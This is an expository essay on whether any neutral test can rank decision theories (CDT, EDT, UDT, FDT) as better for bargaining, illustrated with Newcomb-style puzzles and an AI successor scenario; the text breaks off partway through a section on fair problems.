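# Whether a neutral standard exists for judging one decision theory as better for bargaining

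## The decision theories at issue and a bargaining example

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Decision theorists model the agent's beliefs as probabilities and its values as numbers called utilities. A decision theory is a rule for determining which option is rational given those probabilities and utilities. The leading theories give the same result for most everyday choices, but they differ when somebody has predicted the choice or when another agent reasons in much the same way as the chooser. Both situations are common in bargaining, where each side spends much of its effort guessing what the other will accept.

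The disagreement over decision theory matters in practice when an AI system (the predecessor) hands its hardest bargaining decisions to another system (the successor) that reasons differently. The successor might keep promises that the predecessor would have dropped, or walk away from offers that the predecessor would have taken. Nobody can settle whether the bargaining has improved by looking up the correct decision theory. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of argument without a consensus over Newcomb's problem, the most famous in the field. Whoever judges the successor therefore needs a test that does not assume any of the disputed theories, and it is far from obvious that such a test exists.

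### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two older theories are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent following either one maximises expected utility: it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. The quarrel is over which probability to use. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the states the world might be in, and let O₁ to Oₙ be the outcomes of act A in those states. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives formulas that come to this:

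EDT: EU(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | A) · U(Oₙ)

CDT: EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

Cr stands for credence, the agent's degree of belief, and U for utility. The EDT formula weights each state by its probability *given that* the agent performs A, so the best act is the one the agent would be gladdest to learn it had performed. In the CDT formula, the states must be ones the act doesn't influence, and each keeps the same weight whichever act the agent is considering, so an act is judged only by what it causes.

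The formulas give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

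An EDT agent takes one box. Given that choice, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given the choice of both boxes, the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the million being there, since nothing it does now can move the money. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. The textbook chapter illustrates the causal case with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to be rich. She would signal the agent to take both boxes whether the opaque one was full or empty. One-boxers answer that almost everyone who leaves with a million took one box, but people have long disputed whether that record proves anything.

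The predictor need not be 99% accurate, because with these prizes an EDT agent takes one box against any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal notes that someone could predict with modest accuracy today from ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices, and he thinks taking both boxes is plainly right in such realistic cases. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, so that the chooser could not tell whether she was the real one or the simulation. He concludes that even a CDT agent should then take one box, because her choice may cause the million to be put in. So whether a CDT agent takes two boxes depends on how it believes the prediction works. A CDT bargainer that suspects it is a simulation run by its counterpart may behave much like bargainers that follow rival theories.

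### Updateless and functional decision theory

EDT and CDT agents agree on a different puzzle, and a third kind of agent disagrees with both. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the game will never be repeated.

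Paying causes no gain, so a CDT agent refuses. Once the agent knows the coin fell tails, paying is not evidence of any gain either, so an EDT agent also refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy (a plan for what to do in each situation the agent might meet) of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, uses the earlier calculation. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before any information came in, even after learning that the policy loses it money in this case, so it pays Omega. Dai's first version left the agent's observations out of the calculation but still chose acts one at a time. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum where much of this work first appeared, illustrates the problem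 with an agent that sees a coin toss and then picks $10 or $20, receiving nothing if it would have picked a different amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses act by act can settle for $10. The later version of the theory chooses a whole policy at once, so its agent always gets $20.

How good a policy is depends on the expectations used to choose it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls UDT elegant but adds that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. With Nesov's stakes, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of Omega is below about one third. In the bargaining example below, the best disposition also depends on whom one expects to meet.

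Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), and Levinstein and Soares (2020) later set it out in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The paper compares this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to the same sum while the other's answer stays the same. When an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor worked out the same answer and left the box empty. It therefore gets the same figures as an EDT agent, $990,000 against $11,000, and takes one box. It also pays Omega, because Omega's prediction depends on the same output.

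FDT and EDT disagree about correlations that do not run through the decision procedure. Suppose a house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. If the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because given the letter, paying means there are no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does not affect the termites, and the termites do not depend on anyone's reasoning about whether to pay. A UDT agent also has reason to refuse, because a policy of paying would leave termites just as likely and cost $1,000 whenever the house was sound.

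| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
| Termite letter | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse |

UDT and FDT give the same answers here and are closely related. The form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer selects policies, as UDT does. The two theories differ in how the agent works out what else would change if its decision changed, though this matters less for bargaining than what they share. An FDT agent needs a map of those dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to draw one in general. A UDT agent conditions on its own choice, as an EDT agent does, and this requires a theory of uncertainty about logical facts that is also unfinished.

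### Three shifts a successor might show

Few real systems will follow any of these theories exactly, so it is more useful to ask about three habits, each of which might be stronger or weaker in a successor than in its predecessor.

Updatelessness determines whether an unwelcome demand changes the agent's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each side, unless the victim wires her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts payment. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents pay because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so they are worth blackmailing. An FDT agent refuses, so an accurate blackmailer leaves it alone. If she wrongly starts the program against a refuser 0.09% of the time, the refuser loses $900 on average, while a payer loses $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1%, the refuser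 loses more on average than the payer. A more updateless successor is therefore harder to extort, but it will occasionally take the full loss knowingly.

Commitment-keeping concerns promises and threats that the agent has actually made. In LessWrong's example, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her, and he steals a little. Carrying out the threat would now only leave her worse off, so a CDT agent in her place would not do it, and a Bob who foresees this steals freely. Promises raise the same problem. A driver who can detect lies will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker sincerely promises to pay $1,000 on reaching town. An agent that knows it will see no point in paying once it gets there cannot make that promise sincerely. In many bargains, too, one side performs first and the other later. Commitment-keeping is narrower than updatelessness, because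 the UDT agent never promised Omega anything and pays because it *would have* promised. Commitment-keeping also carries a risk, since two parties who each hurry to commit to a tough position can end up with no deal.

Acausal reasoning means letting a choice depend on its link with other choices or predictions that it does not cause. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prisoners are similar but not identical. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that its partner will choose as it does. Its expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if it stays silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if it confesses, so an EDT agent stays silent. A CDT agent confesses, because confessing shortens its own sentence whatever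 the partner does. Neal thinks the CDT agent is right. The question becomes pressing when copies of one AI system negotiate with each other. An acausal reasoner expects the other copy to be as tough as it is, so it may moderate its demands. If a successor system no longer reasoned this way, both copies of it would push harder.

The habits can change independently. An EDT agent reasons acausally but is not updateless. A CDT agent may keep every promise it has bound itself to without having either of the other two habits. So "the successor has changed its decision theory" is a poor description unless it specifies which habit changed and in which direction.

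### Standards, procedures and what "neutral" means

The description is also ambiguous between a normative standard, which states what makes a choice right, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. CDT as a standard holds that the right act is the one with the best expected effects, and adopting a procedure is an act with effects. If, before the predictor has looked, a causal theorist can make a binding promise to take one box, she will make it, because the promise causes the million to be there. She has then adopted a commitment as her procedure but still holds CDT as her standard.

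Some causal theorists say this. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping all the updateless recommendations but reading them as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues for policy selection partly by considering what sort of agent to build if that agent might meet a blackmailer who can predict it. A causal theorist can agree about which agent to build and still deny that UDT is the standard.

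However, the procedure she adopts will not quite be UDT. A CDT agent will agree to commit to paying Omega if asked before Omega has modelled it. If asked after Omega has made the model but before the coin lands, it will refuse because, as LessWrong points out, its decision can no longer affect the model. A commitment with a causal justification therefore applies only to counterparts who study the agent after the commitment is made, while a UDT agent makes no such distinction. An observer who sees a system turn down a bad deal usually cannot tell whether it is a UDT agent or a CDT agent that has made such a commitment.

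Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors constantly rank decision theories without defining good performance, and he asks for one metric that applies equally to all of them. He proposes the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow a given theory. In Newcomb's problem, under some simplifying assumptions, CDT beats EDT on this metric if installing CDT in place of EDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. Which theory wins is therefore a factual question about how the predictor works.

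That is real progress, but a common metric may not be neutral. Sjölander's metric rates theories by how good they are to instil in people before the predictor acts. Someone who thinks rationality concerns the agent's choice once the boxes are filled can accept all the metric's results without changing her mind.

From here on, a neutral standard means a test whose result does not depend on accepting one of the theories being compared. Dominance looks impartial but fails this definition. One act dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse, holding the rest of the world fixed. But CDT agents hold the prediction fixed, while FDT agents hold fixed the link between prediction and choice, so each side finds that the other takes dominated acts. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance offers no "neutral criterion", and their argument for this does not need FDT to be true. To be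 useful, a test must also measure something that all sides recognise as bargaining well. Ranking theories alphabetically by name would be neutral, but nobody has any reason to care about the result.

A neutral standard is full if it ranks every theory against every other, and partial if it ranks only some pairs. Some partial neutrality is easy to establish. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT agents choose alike wherever the act is correlated only with things it causes. So if a successor takes 1 unit when 5 were on offer, and no prediction or copying was involved, it has bargained badly by the standards of all three theories. It is harder to say how much further a partial standard can extend.

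### The running example

Two parties have 10 units of utility to split. The agent under study meets many counterparts, once each. A share q of them are readers, who correctly predict the agent's policy. They demand 8 if they foresee concession and otherwise offer an even split of 5 each. The remaining counterparts are fixed and demand 8 whatever the agent's policy. The agent is either a conceder, which accepts a demand for 8 and keeps 2, or a refuser, which rejects it and leaves both sides with nothing. Either would accept an even split, but no one offers the conceder one.

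| Policy | Against a reader | Against a fixed counterpart | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuser | 5 | 0 | 5q |

The refuser does better on average when 5q > 2, or q > 0.4. Readers act out of self-interest. A reader who demands 8 gets 8 from a conceder but nothing from a refuser, so it settles for 5 when facing a refuser.

Now suppose a demand for 8 has arrived. Readers never make that demand of a refuser, so a refuser can infer that its counterpart is fixed and that saying no will lose it 2 units for certain and gain it nothing in this deal. CDT and EDT agents that are still free to choose at this point accept. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains the EDT agent's reason using the classic experiment in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The offer has already been made, so rejecting it can no longer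 be good news about what the offer will be. A UDT agent that started out believing q to be above 0.4 still refuses. So does a CDT agent that bound itself to refuse before the readers studied it, which it would have wanted to do at the same threshold.

When q is below 0.4, there is no dispute, because conceding is both the better policy beforehand and the better act afterwards. Above 0.4, each side can cite a figure in its favor. At q = 0.6, the refuser averages 3 units and the conceder 2, but in four deals out of ten the refuser turns down 2 units it knew it could have had.

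## Comparing payoffs, and why each theory wins on its own count

The same bargaining payoffs can be compared in more than one way, and decision theories disagree about which comparison matters. The most natural way to compare two bargainers is to see who ends up with more. If a successor that reasons acausally gets larger sums than its predecessor did, that seems reason enough to call the change an improvement.

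### One record, two averages

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and a twin who reasons as she does. They sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability 0.9. The averages are then:

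Cooperate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Defect: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

Now hold the twin's choice fixed, and let p be the probability that the twin cooperates, whatever the agent does:

Cooperate: p × $1,000,000

Defect: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p. Neither calculation contains an error. They differ only in which kind of probability they use. This difference is familiar from Newcomb's problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

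Suppose we try to decide which calculation to trust by looking at a record of real games. In this record, 1,000 agents cooperate, 1,000 defect, and twins make the same choice nine times in ten.

| | Twin cooperated | Twin defected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 900 received $1,000,000 | 100 received $0 | $900,000 |
| Defectors | 100 received $1,001,000 | 900 received $1,000 | $101,000 |

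An EDT agent compares the average payoffs and finds that cooperators earn far more. A CDT agent compares people whose twins did the same thing and finds that defectors earn $1,000 more in both columns. Another million games would not change either pattern. Treating the averages as decisive already assumes EDT's rule of judging an act together with whatever it indicates, and insisting on comparisons within columns assumes CDT's rule of holding fixed what the act does not cause.

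Each side tries to explain the other's mistake. The philosopher David Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers arrange to receive good news instead of bringing about good outcomes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reply that to work out what she would get from an act, an agent need only consider worlds in which she performs it. Her twin cooperates in nine out of ten of the worlds where she does. They admit that this reasoning can look strange in one mood and obvious in another.

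### Why the rich are rich

The same dispute about Newcomb's problem is nicknamed "Why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers mostly end up far richer, so they ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe makes a similar complaint to her richer rival, who had more money in front of her from the start.

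Lewis's reply is easy to overstate. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and not irrationality as such. Greene thinks a two-boxer should simply accept that rational agents do worse here.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells explains how a two-boxer can accept that without embarrassment. He first sets aside a version of the argument based on "expected return". If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an expected return of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, the same figures as in the twin dilemma. But expected return in this sense is the quantity EDT agents maximise, so the premise that rational people maximise it assumes the conclusion. The better version is an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers get richer, and the best explanation is that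 they choose more rationally.

Wells answers this version with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and collects $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and collects $1,000. Green is poorer but has made no mistake, and Blue leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. In his view, the predictor, like the observer, gives some people better opportunities before anyone has chosen.

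A one-boxer can reject the comparison between Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem. As Wells notes, an EDT agent who knows her own eye colour also takes both boxes in Bluecomb, because her choice gives her no new evidence about her eyes. In Newcomb's problem, her choice does give her evidence about the scan. One-boxers and two-boxers already disagree about whether that difference matters.

Wells's remedy is to compare only agents who had an equal opportunity to succeed. This standard is less impartial than it sounds, because he takes his account of an agent's circumstances from Lewis, who defined them by how outcomes *causally* depend on what the agent does. Equal opportunity therefore means holding constant exactly what a CDT agent holds constant. An EDT agent can object that this removes the link her reasoning relies on. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* contains a joke that helps explain why the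 two-boxer is unmoved. A "Floating Decision Theory" tells someone falling off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be a better outcome, but the faller has no such option. To a two-boxer facing an empty box, the million is equally out of reach.

Wells also constructs a case in which CDT agents end up richer although everyone had the same chances by his standard. A fair coin has determined whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box, but can choose between taking it for free and paying $3,000 for it, which looks absurd. A predictor has foreseen whether she will pay, and has set a light:

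- If the box holds the check and he predicts that she will take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and he predicts that she will pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light.

She can look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

With a perfectly reliable predictor, an EDT agent who sees the light on pays for the box, because paying means the check is certainly inside, and she gains $3,000 net. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the invoice and an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, she also pays, since an average loss of $3,667 is better news than a certain loss of $4,000. Because she knows looking would lead her to waste $3,000, she pays $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, ignores the light, takes the box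 for free and gains $1,000 on average.

This result is awkward for EDT and hard to blame on a biased predictor, but acausal reasoning alone doesn't produce it. An agent that chose a whole policy before seeing the light, judging policies by the evidence they provide, would take the box for free whatever the light showed and gain the same $1,000 as the CDT agent. The case therefore counts against a more acausal successor only if the successor also revises its plans after each new piece of information in the way EDT requires.

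Greene defends judging decision theories by their results, though he doesn't think the results vindicate EDT. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, EDT agents can see the money, take both boxes and tend to end up as poor as CDT agents. He compares a decision theorist to a drug researcher, who varies a treatment, controls for everything else and records what happens. The decision theorist uses thought experiments, in which agents have accurate beliefs and an unlimited ability to think, but still has to decide what to vary.

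If an experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If it varies the decision theory and lets the predictor respond, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more, even with transparent boxes. Greene adds that an EDT agent could run a non-standard experiment that varies the act but leaves the prediction uncontrolled. That experiment would favour one-boxing when the opaque box is closed and two-boxing when it is open. So the experimental method supports three different sets of recommendations, depending on the design.

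Greene prefers to vary the decision theory. An agent's weak memory, false beliefs or bad luck can keep her from her goals, but he finds it odd to count her rationality as another such obstacle. He excludes problems that reward or punish agents just for holding a particular theory, because anyone could construct such a problem against any theory. His approach also avoids a well-known problem for success-based arguments. Suppose smoking is correlated with cancer only because a lesion causes both. Neither refraining from smoking nor adopting a theory that recommends refraining would remove the lesion, so Greene's agent smokes if she enjoys it.

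A CDT agent can give Greene the same answer she would give Sjölander, that she is choosing an act, not a theory. But somebody assessing a successor is choosing a decision-maker, and Greene's experiment is more relevant to that choice. If a developer installs two copies of a cooperative successor that will later meet, the installation causes both to cooperate. Each copy gets $1,000,000, whereas two defectors would get $1,000 each, and a developer who accepts CDT can approve of that. It is harder for her to approve if the other copy belongs to someone else and her installation doesn't affect it.

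### Looking for a shared metric

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that the problem is general, with no agreed metric for judging which theory does better even in a single problem. He suggests that finding one is "decision theory-complete", a term adapted from computer science, meaning that it is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. His reason is that it is fairly easy to match plausible metrics to plausible theories. For example, average earnings among those who performed an act match EDT, while the difference the act made, holding the rest of the world fixed, matches CDT.

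Restricting the comparison to fair problems doesn't help much. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that FDT agents do at least as well as CDT and EDT agents in dilemmas where beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on FDT, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. If it means something closer to causation, a CDT agent will object that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do win in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

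Some people find this exasperating, since the utilities are stated in the problem. One critic of Oesterheld proposed an experiment with the termite letter from the previous section, using 1,000 people of whom half have termites. If everyone would pay on receiving the letter, the 500 people without termites get letters and lose $1,000 each, while the 500 with termites get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for an average loss of $500,500. If everyone would refuse, only the people with termites get letters, and the average loss is $500,000, so refusers lose $500 less on average.

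EDT does worse in that comparison, but it does better if we count only the people who received letters. Among them, payers lost $1,000 each and refusers lost $1,000,000 each. An EDT agent with a letter will say that she belongs to this group. Even if the experiment measures every payoff, it doesn't determine whose payoffs to average.

Oesterheld's argument is compatible with finding some metrics more attractive than others. Someone with no firm view about EDT might find the difference in the twins' earnings, $900,000 against $101,000, compelling and become more sympathetic to EDT. That would be reasonable, but the comparison wouldn't give a CDT agent any reason to change her mind.

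Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend the complaint to the popular idea that rational agents are simply the ones who win. They consider four possible meanings of "winning": avoiding strategies that are certain to turn out worse, performing well in the long run, having performed well so far, and doing what seems right before any theorising. They argue that each either permits a very wide range of behaviour or needs further assumptions to connect it with the agent's goals.

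They also object to judging decision theories by intuition. If acts are good because of their consequences, the feeling that an act is right can't be a separate test of the rule that recommends it. So although many people feel that refusing a blackmailer wins, that feeling can't by itself count against a theory whose followers pay. This argument seems slightly too quick, since an intuition may be a sign that the rule leaves out some consequence. But intuition is hopeless as a way of choosing between theories, because two-boxers have intuitions too.

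One reader complained that "winning" was too vague to argue about and might already include things like fitting the evidence and taking good advice. Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that this vagueness was part of their objection.

### Sure losses

Avoiding strategies that are certain to turn out worse is a more promising test. Both CDT and EDT agents should dislike a series of choices that is certain to leave them poorer than another available series. This requirement is weaker than the causal dominance that favours two-boxing, because it doesn't hold a prediction fixed.

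This standard rules out very little. With a 90% match between twins, a cooperator might get nothing and a defector might get $1,001,000, so neither is certain to do worse. Philosophers have long argued that an agent who violates certain rules of probability or preference is open to a sure loss. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that such arguments show only that a careful agent behaves *as if* it had some set of probabilities and utilities, not which ones. In the running example, a bargainer who expects mostly readers will refuse demands for 8 and one who expects mostly fixed counterparts will concede, yet both can avoid sure losses.

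One objector asked who had ever claimed that avoiding sure losses was enough to guide action, and the authors replied that this style of argument is familiar even if nobody relies on it alone. Another argued that an act can look dominated inside a situation and still win, because a disposition to perform it keeps the situation from arising. That is why readers in the running example never demand 8 from a refuser. The observation is correct, but it doesn't provide a neutral test, because the theories disagree about whether situations that never arose should count.

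Another exchange showed that the test tacitly requires an agent to give some weight to its earlier point of view. An agent might work out at each moment which plans are acceptable, pick one and start on it, then do the same again later. It can still end up with a sure loss unless it also excludes plans that were dominated from its earlier point of view. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention a rival view, "time-slice rationality", on which yesterday's self is effectively a different decision-maker whose losses today's self has no duty to prevent.

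Despite these limits, a sure loss seems to separate CDT from its rivals in one case. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box that she expected him *not* to buy.

Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he loses $0.25. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons from his beliefs about what is already inside. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted the first or second box, and p₀ that she predicted no purchase. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, so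 at least one is a half or more. That box seems to him to be worth at least $1.50, for an expected profit of at least $0.50, and he buys it. Once he has paid, he regards his own choice as evidence, agrees with the seller's estimate and regrets the purchase.

A defender of CDT might object that "expected loss" is again the disputed quantity, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent can't bind himself in advance, and he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He treats that purchase like any other event he can forecast, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, which he could have kept by declining both offers.

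Causal theorists have several replies. One is to deny that a seller could predict them well enough, but she needs very little skill. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. He still expects a profit of at least $0.05, and she makes about $0.055 on each sale. Such predictions are realistic. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A counterpart who has the source code of a deterministic bargaining program can predict it perfectly.

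The buyer could choose by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and if the seller can see that he is about to toss one, she can empty both boxes. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so he chooses a box without tossing the coin.

Causal theorists can also say that a person may rationally judge the same choice differently on different days. CDT agents change their judgment after Newcomb's predictor looks, and EDT agents change theirs when they see inside the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for those cases because the agent loses causal control over the money or learns where it is, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

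Schwarz responds that defenders of CDT should count an act as permissible only if it is best even on the assumption that the agent will choose it. No option in the seller's game passes this test, because whichever box the buyer expects to take, he should prefer the other. Schwarz holds that when no act passes, an agent should remain in a stable state of indecision in which no option looks better than staying undecided. That describes the buyer's predicament well, but he will still end up doing something, and the seller can take his money if she can foresee what he will do.

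This test comes closest to neutrality of all the payoff tests so far, because it relies on the CDT agent's own forecast on Monday, not on EDT. Even so, it doesn't establish that a bargainer should reason acausally. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a CDT agent could use several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the least favourable. He would then decline both boxes, because each is probably empty under at least one of the distributions, but he would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against a twin. So a developer worried about predictable losses of this kind could repair the predecessor without making its successor any more acausal.

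### Learning from what has paid

Perhaps an agent could choose a decision theory by experience rather than argument. It could try various ways of bargaining, keep the ones that earned most, and adopt whatever theory emerged. Procedures like this come with mathematical guarantees that, with enough trials, the gap between the agent's earnings and those of the best available strategy shrinks towards zero.

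Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that such guarantees help with the decisions they care about most. The guarantees assume that the agent can always try again, but some mistakes are permanent. They also assume that the agent can observe what it cares about, but it often sees only a proxy. Both problems arise in high-stakes bargaining, where an agreement may be irreversible and its value may not become clear for decades.

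A good record so far has a different weakness. It is useful only if the causes of past success are still at work. Going with one's gut may be a sensible way to judge a person's character but a poor way to pick stocks. Somebody has to judge which past cases resemble the present one, and if that judgement also rests on a good record, the same question arises again. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that performance is not enough without principles accepted on other grounds, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. They don't claim these principles are objectively correct.

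There is also a more specific reason why a track record isn't neutral between CDT and EDT. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent who faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. This learning rule, which psychologists call the law of effect, leads the agent to behave as EDT requires.

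Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, and the twin dilemma shows why. An agent who keeps records will find that it received $900,000 on average after cooperating and $101,000 after defecting. EDT uses these figures, which are averages *given* the act. CDT instead needs to compare what the agent received with what it would have received on the same occasion by choosing differently. The agent never observes the second amount, so a rule that learns only from observed rewards can't take it into account.

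The result depends on how the recorded moves were chosen. If a tester picks the agent's moves by coin toss while the twin chooses as usual, the twin cooperates equally often whichever move the agent is assigned. Defectors then earn $1,000 more on average, as a CDT agent would expect. Two developers may therefore produce bargaining systems with opposite habits if one trains a system on its own free choices and the other trains it on randomly assigned moves, even though each system has an excellent record in its own training.

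Who gives the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent whose overseer calculates the expected utility of the agent's action and rewards it accordingly. Depending on the situation, the agent's behaviour matches either the decision theory it uses to seek reward or the one the overseer uses to calculate it. A successor that scores highly with such an overseer may only have learned to act on the overseer's decision theory.

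## Choosing the bargaining partners and the measure of success

Suppose a judge has decided whether to average payoffs as an EDT agent or a CDT agent would, and knows what each bargainer earns in any deal she can describe. To rank the bargainers, she must still decide whom they will meet and what she wants the deals to achieve, and either decision can reverse the ranking.

### A problem to defeat any theory

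In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, no strategy does best against every opponent. The LessWrong post *How can we compare decision theories?* gives a short proof. A strategy that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against someone who always defects. A strategy that starts by defecting does worse than it could have against Grim, a player who cooperates until the other player first defects, then always defects. Every strategy falls into at least one of these groups.

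The post then extends the idea to decision theories. If two theories, A and B, really differ, they must recommend different acts in some situation, which we can call Scenario 1. In Scenario 2, a predictor who has already simulated the agent in Scenario 1 lets it take one of two envelopes. The left envelope contains $1,000,000 if the simulated agent did what B recommends, and is empty otherwise. The right envelope always contains $1,000. Followers of B can therefore collect $1,000,000, while followers of A can collect only $1,000. A predictor who rewarded A's recommendation instead would reverse the result, so for any theory, some problem makes a rival look better.

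Suppose Scenario 1 is a demand for 8 of the 10 units in the running example. An investor who wants an easygoing partner might simulate the candidates and pay a premium for one that concedes, while another who wants a tough negotiator to represent her would pay it for one that refuses.

One commenter objected that the simulated agent knows nothing about Scenario 2, and would have taken it into account if it had known. That is right, but the agent would then also need to know how often each scenario occurs. Another commenter imagined a predictor who pays a million to anyone who shares her favourite colour. Whether to say red or blue depends on how many predictors prefer each, and no decision theory supplies that number.

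### Which problems are fair?

The usual reply is that such problems are unfair and shouldn't count. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory wins in every setting, so they limit their claim for FDT to fair problems.

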